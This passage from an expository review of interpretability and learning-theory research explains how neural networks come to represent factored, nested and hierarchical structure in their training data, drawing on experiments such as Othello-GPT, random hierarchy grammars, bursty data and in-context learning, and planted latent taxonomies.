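The researchers also ran the independent-factor experiment on recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network with 32 activations matched the transformers, using about 10 dimensions. With 64 activations, it used about 16. LSTMs spread their activations over more dimensions, even at the smaller size. All of these networks were closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, including a recurrent network with 256 activations, which had enough room for the joint representation. Attention therefore isn't necessary for factoring, although transformers factor more sharply.

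### Data from several sources

Text on the internet comes from many kinds of sources, such as forum posts and instruction manuals, but a given document usually comes from just one. The sources are therefore not all active at once, as factors are. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) show in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* that a predictor of such data has to estimate which source it is reading and, for each source, what state that source would be in if it had produced the text.

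If *w* is the probability of source A, the belief state is the list (*w***b**_A, (1 − *w*)**b**_B), where **b**_A and **b**_B are the beliefs about the states within each source. As evidence for A accumulates, the part of the list for B shrinks towards zero. Each source's beliefs should therefore form a cone in activation space that is widest where the source is certain to be active.

One test used two versions of Mess3 that have the same three tokens but different probabilities. Each sequence of 127 tokens came from a single version, chosen at random. A linear map from the trained transformer's activations to the beliefs had an *R*² of about 0.985 on new sequences. The *R*² for an untrained network was 0.45, because even random weights preserve some information about recent tokens. The beliefs vary in five dimensions but the next-token probabilities vary in only two, so the trained model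 had kept information that matters only for later tokens.

This result also helps with the averaging problem. In the 0.53 example, the predictor doesn't know which of two sources is active, and the factors are independent within each source. The predictor needs the probability of each source and separate beliefs about the factors for each one, because a single set of factor beliefs isn't enough. For two sources with five three-state factors each, that takes 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 numbers instead of 485. Ray and colleagues expect models to combine the two kinds of structure in this way, but they haven't tested it.

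The data determine the best predictor's beliefs, but how a network arranges them also depends on its design and training. In Ray and colleagues' work, the low-dimensional patterns appear most cleanly when training starts from small weights. Drawing on deep learning theory, they suggest that a network with large initial weights can fit the data by recombining the random features it starts with (lazy training), while one with small initial weights has to build new features (rich training). They also point out that the same information can be arranged differently in the same number of dimensions, for instance with the source probability on its own axis instead of as the size of each cone.

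### A hidden variable planted in text

All of these processes are far simpler than language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to get closer to language by adding a known hidden variable to text generated by the language model Gemma 2 2B. At each token, the method pushed the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions, taken from a tool that breaks activations down into features. The push was strong enough to influence word choice but left the text readable.

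The active direction is the hidden state. The eight states form a ring, and at each token the process stays in its current state with probability 0.95 or moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so a state lasts about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens and trained a new transformer, the student, only on these. For each new token, Jerpelea recomputed the writer's activations for the earlier text without any push, so the token depended only on the visible text and the current direction. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the beliefs of an ideal observer, who sees only the text but knows the ring's probabilities and how likely each token is under each direction.

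A second student was a matched control. Its text used the same eight directions for the same lengths of time, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven states, so the only difference was which states followed each other.

On text from the ring process, a probe for the ideal observer's beliefs had an *R*² of 0.49 for the main student and 0.41 for the control. The main student's probe identified the current state correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the control's and 76% for the ideal observer. Most of the probe's success therefore comes from words that reveal the current state, which both students had learned to recognise. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference to knowledge of the ring. As a check, the two students were indistinguishable before the first switch in each document, where knowing which state follows which can't help.

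Jerpelea then asked whether the eight states themselves form a ring in the student's activations. The average activations were in the right circular order, but this could happen even if the model hadn't learned the ring. After a switch, the activations may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and averaging would then pull neighbours together.

When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two strongest directions. A search elsewhere found a circle that accounted for 38% of the variation among the eight averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring. It ranked near the middle for the control and for a student trained on text without any pushing. An ordering accounts for 2/7 (about 29%) of the variation on average, so the ring is there but fairly weak. The evidence is also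 correlational, since Jerpelea didn't change the activations to see whether the student uses the ring.

The control makes this good evidence that the order of the hidden states shaped the representation, but the result doesn't favour the composition explanation over the token-pattern one. Words typical of neighbouring states appear in the same documents more often than words typical of distant states, and how often depends only on the distance around the ring. The same symmetry puts the months in a circle. In the control's text, every pair of states is equally likely to be adjacent, so neither explanation predicts a ring. The experiment also planted only one variable, with eight values, so it can't test whether a model would separate several factors in realistic text.

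### Objects in videos

We can think of the objects in a scene as factors too. In *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the same data with different objectives. They used five sets of simulated videos, from simple moving cubes to realistic three-dimensional objects that collide.

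One network learned to predict its own representation of the next frame, with the prediction trained to be closer to the representation of the true next frame than to those of other frames. A comparison network saw single frames and learned to match each one with an altered copy of itself. To test how the networks represented objects, the researchers took pairs of frames in which only one object had changed. They then trained a linear classifier to identify that object from the size of the change in each activation.

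When the network that predicted the next frame had the most training data, the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time on the two simplest sets and about 70% of the time on the others. For the comparison network, it was close to chance. A second pair of networks, which learned to reconstruct images, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. On the realistic scenes, the network trained on single frames separated the objects much less well than the one trained to predict, but it reconstructed new images better.

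This suggests that motion makes it useful to separate objects, since an object's parts move together and two objects can move apart. But prediction isn't the only difference between the two objectives. In two of the sets, the network that predicted the next frame also received information about the action about to change the scene, which could help it distinguish the objects. The other three sets had no such information, so this can't be the whole explanation. The alterations used to make copies of frames could also have taught the comparison network to ignore details that identify objects.

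The objects shared many of the same activations instead of getting completely separate directions like the five factors did. Moving a red cube changed the activations in much the same way as moving a blue cube in the same direction. A competing design with a separate slot for each object showed less of this similarity between movements and often predicted less accurately. Saanum and colleagues suggest that partly sharing activations lets a network apply what it learns about one object to another. If they are right, representing parts completely separately isn't always best, because the parts may follow the same rules.

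### The squares of an Othello board

The best-known example of object-like variables in a sequence model is Othello-GPT, a transformer introduced by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and every move must flip at least one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the model never received the rules or the board position, and that a move's legality depends on the arrangement of discs across the whole board.

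Li's group found that probes could read the state of each square from the activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe read a different disc on a square, the model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could lead to that board. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probes read, which many probing studies don't test. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that simple additions to the activations can flip the represented state of a square.

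Later reassessments have mostly supported the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2, on Othello moves. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. Since the models have very different designs, the similarity suggests that the game data is the common cause. But they were all trained on Othello moves, so comparing them can't show which property of those moves matters.

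The factoring theory explains only part of what Othello-GPT does. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁰ conceivable boards, but describing a board square by square takes at most 128 numbers. This description loses no information, because the list of moves determines the board completely, and a belief that is certain about every square is always a product of separate beliefs about each square.

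However, the squares can't update separately. Whether a disc flips depends on the discs next to it and at the far end of the line, so the table for a move is not a tensor product. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work indicating that the model first updates its board representation and then uses it to predict legal moves. Linear probes can also detect which discs are flipping at each move. Othello-GPT therefore stores the squares as separate parts but, unlike a model of the five independent factors, has to combine them at every move.

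## Learning nested composition through correlations

The five factors are all on one level, as are the squares of the Othello board. In language, parts also nest, as words form phrases and phrases form clauses, and many different strings can play the same role in a sentence. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced an artificial language, the random hierarchy model, to measure how much data a network needs to learn this kind of structure.

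### A grammar with random rules

The model starts with one hidden symbol and rewrites it as a short string of symbols from the level below. It rewrites each of those in the same way, and the symbols at the lowest level are the visible tokens. Four numbers describe the grammar:

- *v*, the vocabulary size, is the number of different symbols at each level.
- *m* is the number of strings that can stand for each hidden symbol, all equally likely.
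- *s*, the branching factor, is the length of each string.
- *L*, the depth, is the number of rounds of rewriting, so a line has *s*^*L* tokens.

The researchers draw the rules at random and then keep them fixed. No two symbols share a string, so every string identifies the symbol above it. Strings that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms.

Here is a small grammar with *v* = 3, *m* = 2, *s* = 2 and *L* = 2:

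| Top symbol | Becomes | Middle symbol | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A A or B C | A | a b or c a |
| Q | A B or C C | B | b b or a c |
| R | B B or C A | C | c c or b a |

For example, Q can become A B, then A can become c a and B can become b b, which gives the line c a b b. The grammar produces 24 of the 81 possible four-token lines.

### Finding the hidden symbols by counting

A learner that sees only the finished lines can still discover the middle symbols. It needs to count how often each token comes last after each opening pair:

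| Opening pair | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c a | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| c c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The rows for a b and c a are identical because both pairs stand for A, and the choice between them affects nothing else in the line. If the learner groups pairs with identical rows, it gets three groups that match A, B and C. It can then replace each pair with its group, so c a b b becomes A B, and look for synonyms among pairs of groups.

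In a deeper grammar, A A and B C would have the same correlations with the rest of the line, so a learner could tell that they share a parent. In this one, the line has nothing outside the pair to correlate with. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) points out that a learner can't tell from the lines alone which top-level strings belong to which top symbol. It would also need each line's label (P, Q or R).

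### How much data each level takes

A learner can only estimate these rows from data. In 60 lines, it sees the opening a b about 10 times, followed by a final b about 5 times, give or take 1.6. After the opening b b, a final b appears about 2.5 times on average, give or take 1.4, so the learner can easily confuse the two rows. In 6,000 lines, the counts of final b are about 500 and 250, with errors of around 15.

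The same comparison of signal and noise gives the amount of data needed for classification, where a network reads the tokens and predicts the top symbol. From a given class, there are *m*^*L* sequences of choices that lead to a string at a given position, spread over *mv* possible strings. Each string therefore gets *m*^*L*/(*mv*) of them on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies, and its relative variation is about one over the square root of that average. This is the signal. In *P* training examples with *n*_c classes, each combination of string and class appears about *P*/(*n*_c*mv*) times, so the relative sampling noise is one over the square root of that. Signal and noise are equal when

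*P* = *n*_c *m*^*L*

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about this many examples. With 8 classes, *v* = *m* = 8, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3, the formula gives 4,096 examples, while the grammar can generate 16.8 million different lines. Two-layer networks, tested on grammars of depth 2, learned the task only when trained on a large share of all possible lines.

They also tested whether the deep networks had found the hidden symbols by swapping strings for their synonyms and measuring how much the activations changed. From the second layer on, the activations stopped changing when synonyms were swapped at the lowest level, at about the training-set size at which the networks learned to classify. This applies the sameness test for a learned abstraction directly to different strings with the same meaning.

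For next-token prediction, the counterpart comes from Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. They calculated how strongly the last token correlates with earlier ones. The correlation depends on the level ℓ of the lowest hidden symbol that the two tokens have in common, and it stands out from the sampling noise once the number of training examples reaches

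*P*_ℓ = *v* *m*^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − *m*/*v*^(*s*−1))

Apart from the denominator, this counts the choices that determine the two tokens. There are *v* options for the shared symbol, *m* for its first rewriting, and *m* on each of the two branches at every level below. For one grammar that they tested, with *v* = 32, *m* = 8, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3, the formulas give:

| Shared symbol | Earlier tokens the model can use | Examples needed | Average number of possible last tokens |
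|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| Level 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

The loss of trained transformers fell in steps that roughly matched these predictions. When the researchers shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step. They also tested convolutional networks, which process neighbouring tokens in groups, by changing the input so that a hidden symbol was either rewritten differently or replaced with another symbol. Once the training set passed the threshold for a level, the appropriate layers still responded to a new symbol but no longer to a new rewriting of the same one.

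Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) later revised the estimate of how many examples a network needs to learn the deeper levels, in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. They studied diffusion models, which learn to restore data corrupted by random noise. They argue that once a network has found the lower hidden symbols, it can correlate those symbols with a visible token, which gives a stronger signal than the raw tokens do. The number of examples needed then grows as *v* *m*^(ℓ+1), so each extra level multiplies that number by *m* instead of *m*².

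For the third level in the table, that is about an eighth as many examples. The new formula fitted an experiment that compared the levels of a single grammar. But the experiment that directly measured how the number of examples needed changes with *m* used grammars of depth 2, where both formulas give *m*³, so it can't show which formula is right.

In both formulas, deeper symbols take more data to learn because they are further from the tokens the model has to predict. Each rule between a string and its target averages over *m* equivalent choices, which multiplies the data needed by *m*. The hardest strings to group are therefore the highest ones in token prediction and the lowest ones in classification, where the target is at the top.

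Korchinski and colleagues tested an algorithm whose prediction target moves up the levels of the grammar as it learns. The algorithm groups strings, relabels the data with those groups, and then predicts the new labels instead of the tokens. It needs about *v* *m*³ examples, however deep the grammar is. With *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and five levels, that is about 16,000 examples, compared with 8.4 million for token prediction, ignoring constant factors. In their experiments, the number of examples needed grew as *m* to the power 3.1 for the algorithm and 2.9 for a neural network built on the same principle, close to the predicted 3.

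### Two stages of one process

For data like this, the two explanations of learned concepts describe two stages of one process. The hidden symbols produce correlations among the tokens, and the network uses those correlations to recover the symbols. The composition explanation predicts which variables the network will form, while the token-pattern explanation predicts how it finds them and how much data it needs.

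The theory also gives a ranking of patterns among patterns, which was missing for the BAA language. A grammar has an enormous number of possible regularities among its learned groups, but the strength of each depends on *m* and on distance in the tree, so we can calculate which ones a network will detect first.

The weak point is that, as Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge, nobody has proved that deep networks trained by gradient descent follow this clustering procedure. Proofs exist for a single training step in simplified networks. The remaining evidence is that networks need about as much data as the procedure does and become insensitive to synonyms at the same point.

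### When the correlations are too weak

If a correlation is smaller than the sampling noise, the network behaves as if its context were shorter. It predicts well from nearby tokens but doesn't use the others, even though they contain useful information. More data solves this problem only if a correlation exists.

At *m* = *v*^(*s*−1), every possible string stands for some hidden symbol. All token sequences are then equally likely, and no token helps predict another. The hierarchy still generates the data, but representing it would not help a model trained to predict tokens.

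In a more informative case, the hidden symbols would be useful but leave no correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues built classification tasks in which every string, at every level, is equally common in every class. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the name homogeneous features model for this kind of data. In the simplest version, which has two symbols, 0 becomes 00 or 11 and 1 becomes 01 or 10. The class is 1 exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of 1s, so seeing all but one of the tokens gives no information about the class.

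Deep convolutional networks failed on these tasks, although their layers matched the structure of the hierarchy. Their error stayed near that of random guessing, particularly with more than two symbols, even when they trained on over 90% of all possible lines. This is the best evidence in this line of work that composition alone isn't enough for networks to learn the hidden symbols, even when those symbols would let them solve the task.

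But transformers did learn the process in which a third bit shows whether two random bits differ, which also has no correlation between any two tokens. A pattern over three bits has only eight combinations, so a network can learn it from triples. Learning depends on whether some pattern is both small enough and strong enough to detect. For the homogeneous model, the smallest informative pattern is the whole line.

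### Text, images and less regular grammars

Natural text has no known grammar, so tests on real data check the weaker prediction that networks learn to use longer contexts as they get more data. Cagnetta and Wyart trained character-level transformers on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. In Shakespeare, the correlation between two characters falls as the distance between them to the power −1.4, while sampling noise falls as one over the square root of the number of examples. Doubling the usable context should therefore take about 2^2.8, or 7, times as many examples. The points at which the loss levelled off for different context lengths agreed with this prediction.

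Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They saved copies of the model during training and measured correlations in the text each copy generated. For about the first 70 million training tokens, the correlations were no larger than expected by chance. As training continued, they extended over longer and longer distances. After a billion tokens, the model wrote passages such as "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay."

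For images, they trained another diffusion model on small ImageNet pictures and compared its output with real pictures, using the layers of a separate image-recognition network. The generated pictures first matched real ones in the network's early layers, which respond to small details, and later in its deeper layers, which capture larger structures.

These results fit the theory, but any learner that picks up short patterns before long ones would produce the same results. Neither test looked for hidden symbols inside the models or showed that such symbols formed by grouping synonyms.

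Real sentences also don't share one fixed tree, and the same string can be parsed in several ways. "The complex houses", for example, can be a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allowed hidden symbols to become either two or three symbols, which creates this kind of ambiguity. They showed that a learner can resolve it by combining the correlations between the label and pairs or triples of symbols. Convolutional networks and transformers again needed about as much data as the theory predicted, so learning doesn't require a fixed tree, at least for classification.

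Learning level by level may be less general. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers to predict the last of four tokens in grammars whose rules have unequal probabilities. In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely rewritings, the models first learned to use the neighbouring token, after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size *V*, and then the first two tokens, after a number proportional to *V*³. With 48 symbols, the plateau between the two stages ended after roughly a thousand times as many steps as the first stage took.

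In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few likely rewritings, the models learned everything in one step, which took time proportional to √*V*. This doesn't contradict the earlier theory, because the random hierarchy model's thresholds also lie close together when *m* is small. But Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta can derive the timing only for the neighbouring token, and they leave open whether correlations explain the second stage.

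### Hierarchy and three known mechanisms

A hierarchy might also explain some of the internal machinery of language models. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, studied three phenomena:

- Induction heads copy repeated strings.
- Function vectors are activations that summarise a task from examples. Inserting them into a prompt without examples makes the right answer more likely.
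- The Hydra effect occurs when researchers disable one layer and later layers compensate.

They trained transformers with 17 million parameters on two artificial languages. One came from a grammar that divides documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. In the other, an n-gram process generated each token from only the few tokens before it.

Rohweder and colleagues report that the grammar-trained model developed induction heads and function vectors after about 6,000 steps, and that a probe on its middle layers could recover about 90% of the links in the sentences' trees. They found that all three phenomena developed similarly in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They found none of them in the n-gram model.

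This comparison can't show that the hierarchy is responsible, because the two languages differ in other ways too. The n-gram rules are the same in every document, so a model gains nothing by copying from earlier text. By the paper's formula, the tokens have the same order of probability after every context, and the context changes only how steeply the probabilities fall. The languages also differ in their word frequencies, and the settings list ten document repetitions for the grammar but none for the n-gram process. A better control would repeat strings within each document without nesting them. Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, which an induction head can solve, uses data of this kind.

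The evidence for the Hydra effect has another problem. Rohweder and colleagues disable a layer, measure how far the correct token's score falls at the next layer, and count a fall as the effect. But full compensation would leave the score unchanged, so they may be measuring dependence between layers instead of repair.

They also give a theoretical argument. If a hidden variable affects distant parts of a text, a good predictor has to retrieve information about it from earlier text, which favours something like an induction head. If several passages reveal the same variable, several components can carry that information, and one can replace another. This second step assumes that training spreads information across components, which nobody has proved for transformers.

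The argument also doesn't require nesting. A single topic that persists through a document would meet its assumptions, and so would the favoured colour of a line of shapes. Rohweder and colleagues claim that hierarchy is sufficient for the three phenomena, not that it is necessary.

### Sudden learning when separate facts connect

In the random hierarchy model, a network improves suddenly when a correlation rises above the noise. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes another cause of sudden improvement, based on how facts link up.

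Their language combines a grammar with restrictions on which words can go together. It has 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any entity can have any property of its class, but the training data contains only 15% of these pairs. A transformer learned to generate sentences, put scrambled ones in order, and write sentences that include given words.

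The model learned in three phases. Within about 100 steps it was producing grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it improved at the other two tasks. At about 10,000 steps it started making real progress on which descriptions fit which entities, and its accuracy on these then rose to between 30 and 35%. Memorising the pairs in the training data would have given about 15%, or 20% at best, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

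Suppose the data contains "tall man", "walking man" and "walking lawyer", but never "tall lawyer". If we link each entity to the properties it appears with, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walking" and "man" to "tall". A learner could infer that lawyers can be tall. If "telephone" and "ringing" are linked only to each other, no path connects "telephone" to "tall", and the learner has no basis for inferring that telephones can be tall.

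Percolation theory describes how such paths form as links appear at random. At first, the nodes form many small clusters. Once the number of links passes a threshold, a large share of the nodes quickly joins one cluster. For |*E*| entities and |*K*| properties, the threshold is about √(|*E*||*K*|) links. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the time before the model starts to generalise.

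Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and found this square-root relationship for the model's accuracy on descriptions. The number of properties didn't affect how soon the model learned the grammar or the rules for verbs, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

The theory is better at predicting how the delay changes than how long it lasts. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is only about 4,000 pairs. The training data contains 243,000 pairs, and after 10,000 batches the model had almost certainly seen far more than 4,000 of them. It may need to see each pair many times before it learns the link. The theory also doesn't explain why, in the task of unscrambling descriptive sentences, the delay grew as the number of properties to the power 3/2.

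## Experiments that remove or plant structure in training data

Researchers designed every regularity in the artificial grammars. Other training-data ablations start with an existing data set, such as ordinary text, and some replace part of it with another kind of data.

### Repeated characters and changing labels

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigates which properties of the training data produce this ability. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A 12-layer transformer read eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

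In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth drawing's character appeared three times among the first eight drawings. Another character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label didn't work. The remaining sequences were random. With 1,600 characters, the first eight drawings in a random sequence include the ninth drawing's character only about 0.5% of the time. A model can therefore predict the ninth label in a bursty sequence by copying it from the context, but in a random sequence it almost always needs a label stored in its weights.

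Two tests measured these abilities separately. In the copying test, the model saw four drawings each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in every sequence. The memory test used familiar characters with their usual labels, and no character appeared twice in a sequence. As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, models got better at copying and worse at remembering. Raising the number of training characters from 100 to 1,600, with that share fixed at 90%, had the same effect. More characters also means fewer exposures to each one, but the model trained on 1,600 learned the labels more slowly even when compared at equal exposures per character.

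Chan and colleagues then gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence. This strengthened copying, because a model that relies on its weights can only guess among a character's labels, while one that copies from the context can bring the loss to zero.

Models couldn't keep both abilities in most of these experiments, but they could when some characters were much more common than others. In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank (Zipf's law). With 1,600 characters, this would give the most common one 13% of all occurrences and the rarest 0.008%. When the distribution was about this uneven, models remembered the ten most common characters and could still copy labels for new ones, but they never memorised the rare ones. Recurrent networks of the same size trained on the same data didn't learn to copy labels.

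The results on burstiness favour the token-pattern explanation, because the useful regularity is just that a label recurs after similar drawings. They also agree with Zucchet and colleagues' recall experiments, where repetition within a sequence made copying appear sooner. But the number of different characters changed along with burstiness, since a bursty sequence contains at most four and a random one nearly always contains eight. The result with several labels fits the composition explanation just as well, because the label chosen for a sequence is a hidden setting that persists through it, like the favoured colour of a line of shapes. In these experiments, the models learned a general way of using context, which is different from forming a category.

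Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, removed a looser kind of repetition from ordinary text: pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "opened in 1912" and "closed in 1950". They identified these pairs by checking whether training a model on one phrase improved its prediction of the other. Removing the phrases lowered accuracy on in-context tasks by 51%, while removing text at random lowered it by 2%. The drop persisted when they did not count repeated strings of words as parallel phrases.

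The random removal controls for the damage that any deletion does. But a template is both a token pattern and a reusable part with gaps to fill, so this experiment doesn't support one explanation over the other. Removing the phrases may also have removed a topic or vocabulary they shared.

### Removing and adding runs of one token

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed much simpler patterns. They worked with a two-layer transformer that has 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no feedforward parts. For every token in a text, they measured how each head responds to it. They made small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and calculated

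χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

Here φ is the rise in average loss when only that head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the one token, and *L* is the average loss. This quantity, the susceptibility, estimates how φ would shift if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, and a program called UMAP can draw the tokens on a flat map, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. On the original model's map, spaces and line breaks formed a protruding "fin", ordered by how many spacing characters came just before each one.

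To remove the fin, Wang and Murfet replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces followed by line breaks with a single line break. After retraining, the tokens that had made up the fin were spread across another part of the map. To create a new fin, they gave every closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets, so each bracket became about 13 on average. The retrained model's map had a fin of delimiters, ordered by the number of delimiters before each one.

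Both changes seem to have left most of what the models learned intact. The model trained on extra brackets had almost the same loss on the original text as the original model. The model trained without runs of spaces did slightly worse than the original model on the original text but about equally well on text without the runs.

These results favour the token-pattern explanation, since run length is a property of the tokens alone, but the evidence is fairly weak. Wang and Murfet judged the fins by eye on UMAP maps, which can distort distances. They also mapped the bracket model on text with the extra brackets but the original model on ordinary text, where long runs of brackets are rare. The original model might have shown a similar fin on the altered text. A fin also doesn't show that a model represents run length in its activations or uses it.

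In another experiment, Wang and Murfet changed how much individual tokens counted in the loss, without changing the text. Tokens that complete a repeated pair, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", stood out along the second-strongest direction of variation in the susceptibilities. For the tokens that stood out most, they multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and they trained four models with each setting.

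With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. Models with the normal weight typically had one, while those with a weight of 4 often had three and formed them earlier. This supports the idea that repeated pairs produce the copying circuit, and it is better evidence than an experiment that deletes text because all the models were trained on the same text. However, no setting gave zero weight to an equal number of random tokens, and the tokens were selected using the original model's responses rather than a definition of repetition. The responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat.

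### Counting brackets or checking how they nest

Wang and Murfet also tried to control whether a model learns about nesting. They reused an earlier task in which transformers judge whether strings of up to 40 brackets are correctly nested. Half of the 200,000 training strings are correct, like (()()), and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No training string has equal numbers in the wrong order, like ))((.

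A model can get every training example right either by checking that the brackets are correctly nested or by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Strings like ))(( show which rule it has learned, because their counts are equal but their brackets are not correctly nested. The average accuracy of 100 models on these strings was 31%, so most had learned to compare the counts.

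Wang and Murfet then replaced over a third of the incorrect training strings with near misses such as (()))), which would be correct without its last two brackets. Both rules reject these strings, so a model could still use either one. Yet all 100 models trained on the new data learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. The average rose to 50% when the replacements were instead strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by exactly two and that tend to have more closing than opening brackets partway through.

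They had predicted both directions. In their theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, training favours the one that tolerates more variation in the weights. Susceptibilities show which examples would make a solution less tolerant. The near misses made the nesting solution less tolerant, as intended. The second set was supposed to make the counting solution less tolerant, but it mainly made the nesting solution more tolerant. So the theory correctly identified effective examples, but it was wrong about how the second set would work.

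In every version of the data, half the strings are correctly nested, but many models learned only to count, so nested data is not enough to produce a variable for nesting. This doesn't refute the composition explanation, which predicts that models learn variables that improve prediction. The counts already determine every label here, so a variable for nesting wouldn't improve prediction. Besides changing the proportion of near misses, the interventions repeated each new string two or four times and made other incorrect strings less common.

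### Planting a family tree in ordinary text

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) planted a hierarchy in models that had already learned a good deal of language. The hierarchy is a tree that splits in two at three levels, with eight made-up entities at the bottom. Each branching point has two properties, which every entity below it shares. Two entities in the same lowest-level pair therefore share six properties. Entities from different pairs share four if they are in the same half of the tree and two if they aren't.

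The training text stated these facts in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", using 30 different phrasings, and never mentioned the categories. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch contained such sentences, which made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens. The rest was the model's usual training text. The main models were Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B, both partway through their original training.

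To test for categories, Sobotka and colleagues taught the models another property that applied to only one entity. Suppose the text says that bisder "chubbles bragely" but never mentions this about its partner, ruper. Six control properties each appear with one entity from outside the pair. If a model treats bisder and ruper as the same kind of thing, it should extend bisder's property to ruper more readily than it extends the controls. The measure, called the induction advantage, is

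log *p*(new property | ruper) − average of log *p*(control property | ruper)

The researchers averaged their measurements over 12 phrasings, ten of which were absent from training, and repeated the experiment with three sets of made-up words. Both models extended the new property more strongly within the pair than outside it. When they removed the shared properties from training, the difference disappeared.

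The activations changed too. A clustering program recovered the full tree from OLMo 2 1B's activations and nearly the full tree from Pythia-160M's, but it could do neither before the models were trained on the new facts. The program always produces a balanced tree, which makes the task easier, but there are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The results pass two of the three tests for a learned abstraction, sameness and carry-over. They don't show that the models use the similarities they have formed, because nobody altered the activations.

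The composition explanation predicts these categories, because the tree generates the properties. But a table of which entities appear with which properties also predicts them, just as the counts for canaries and oaks separated animals from plants. Bisder and ruper have identical rows in the table, so any method that factorises it gives them the same vector.

Removing the shared properties removed both the tree and this co-occurrence pattern. It also appears to have removed every sentence about ruper, since its shared properties were the only facts the models read about it. A better control would give each entity six properties and keep each property equally common, but assign them so that they don't form a tree. The Oxford control language, which replaced BAA with ABA, came closer to this kind of control.

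Models pretrained on more ordinary text developed a larger induction advantage. Larger models developed a smaller advantage after the same amount of new data, and they memorised the facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can store each fact separately before grouping the entities would help much. This is plausible, but the models also differed in learning rate, because each kept the one from its original training.

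Both the facts and the within-pair advantage faded within a few hundred steps after the new sentences stopped. Models retrained on the same entities, regrouped into a different tree, learned the new categories less well than models that had never seen the old ones. When a prompt contained enough repeated examples of a different grouping, Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 1B extended a new property according to that grouping rather than the one learned in training.

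### How much task data a comparison needs

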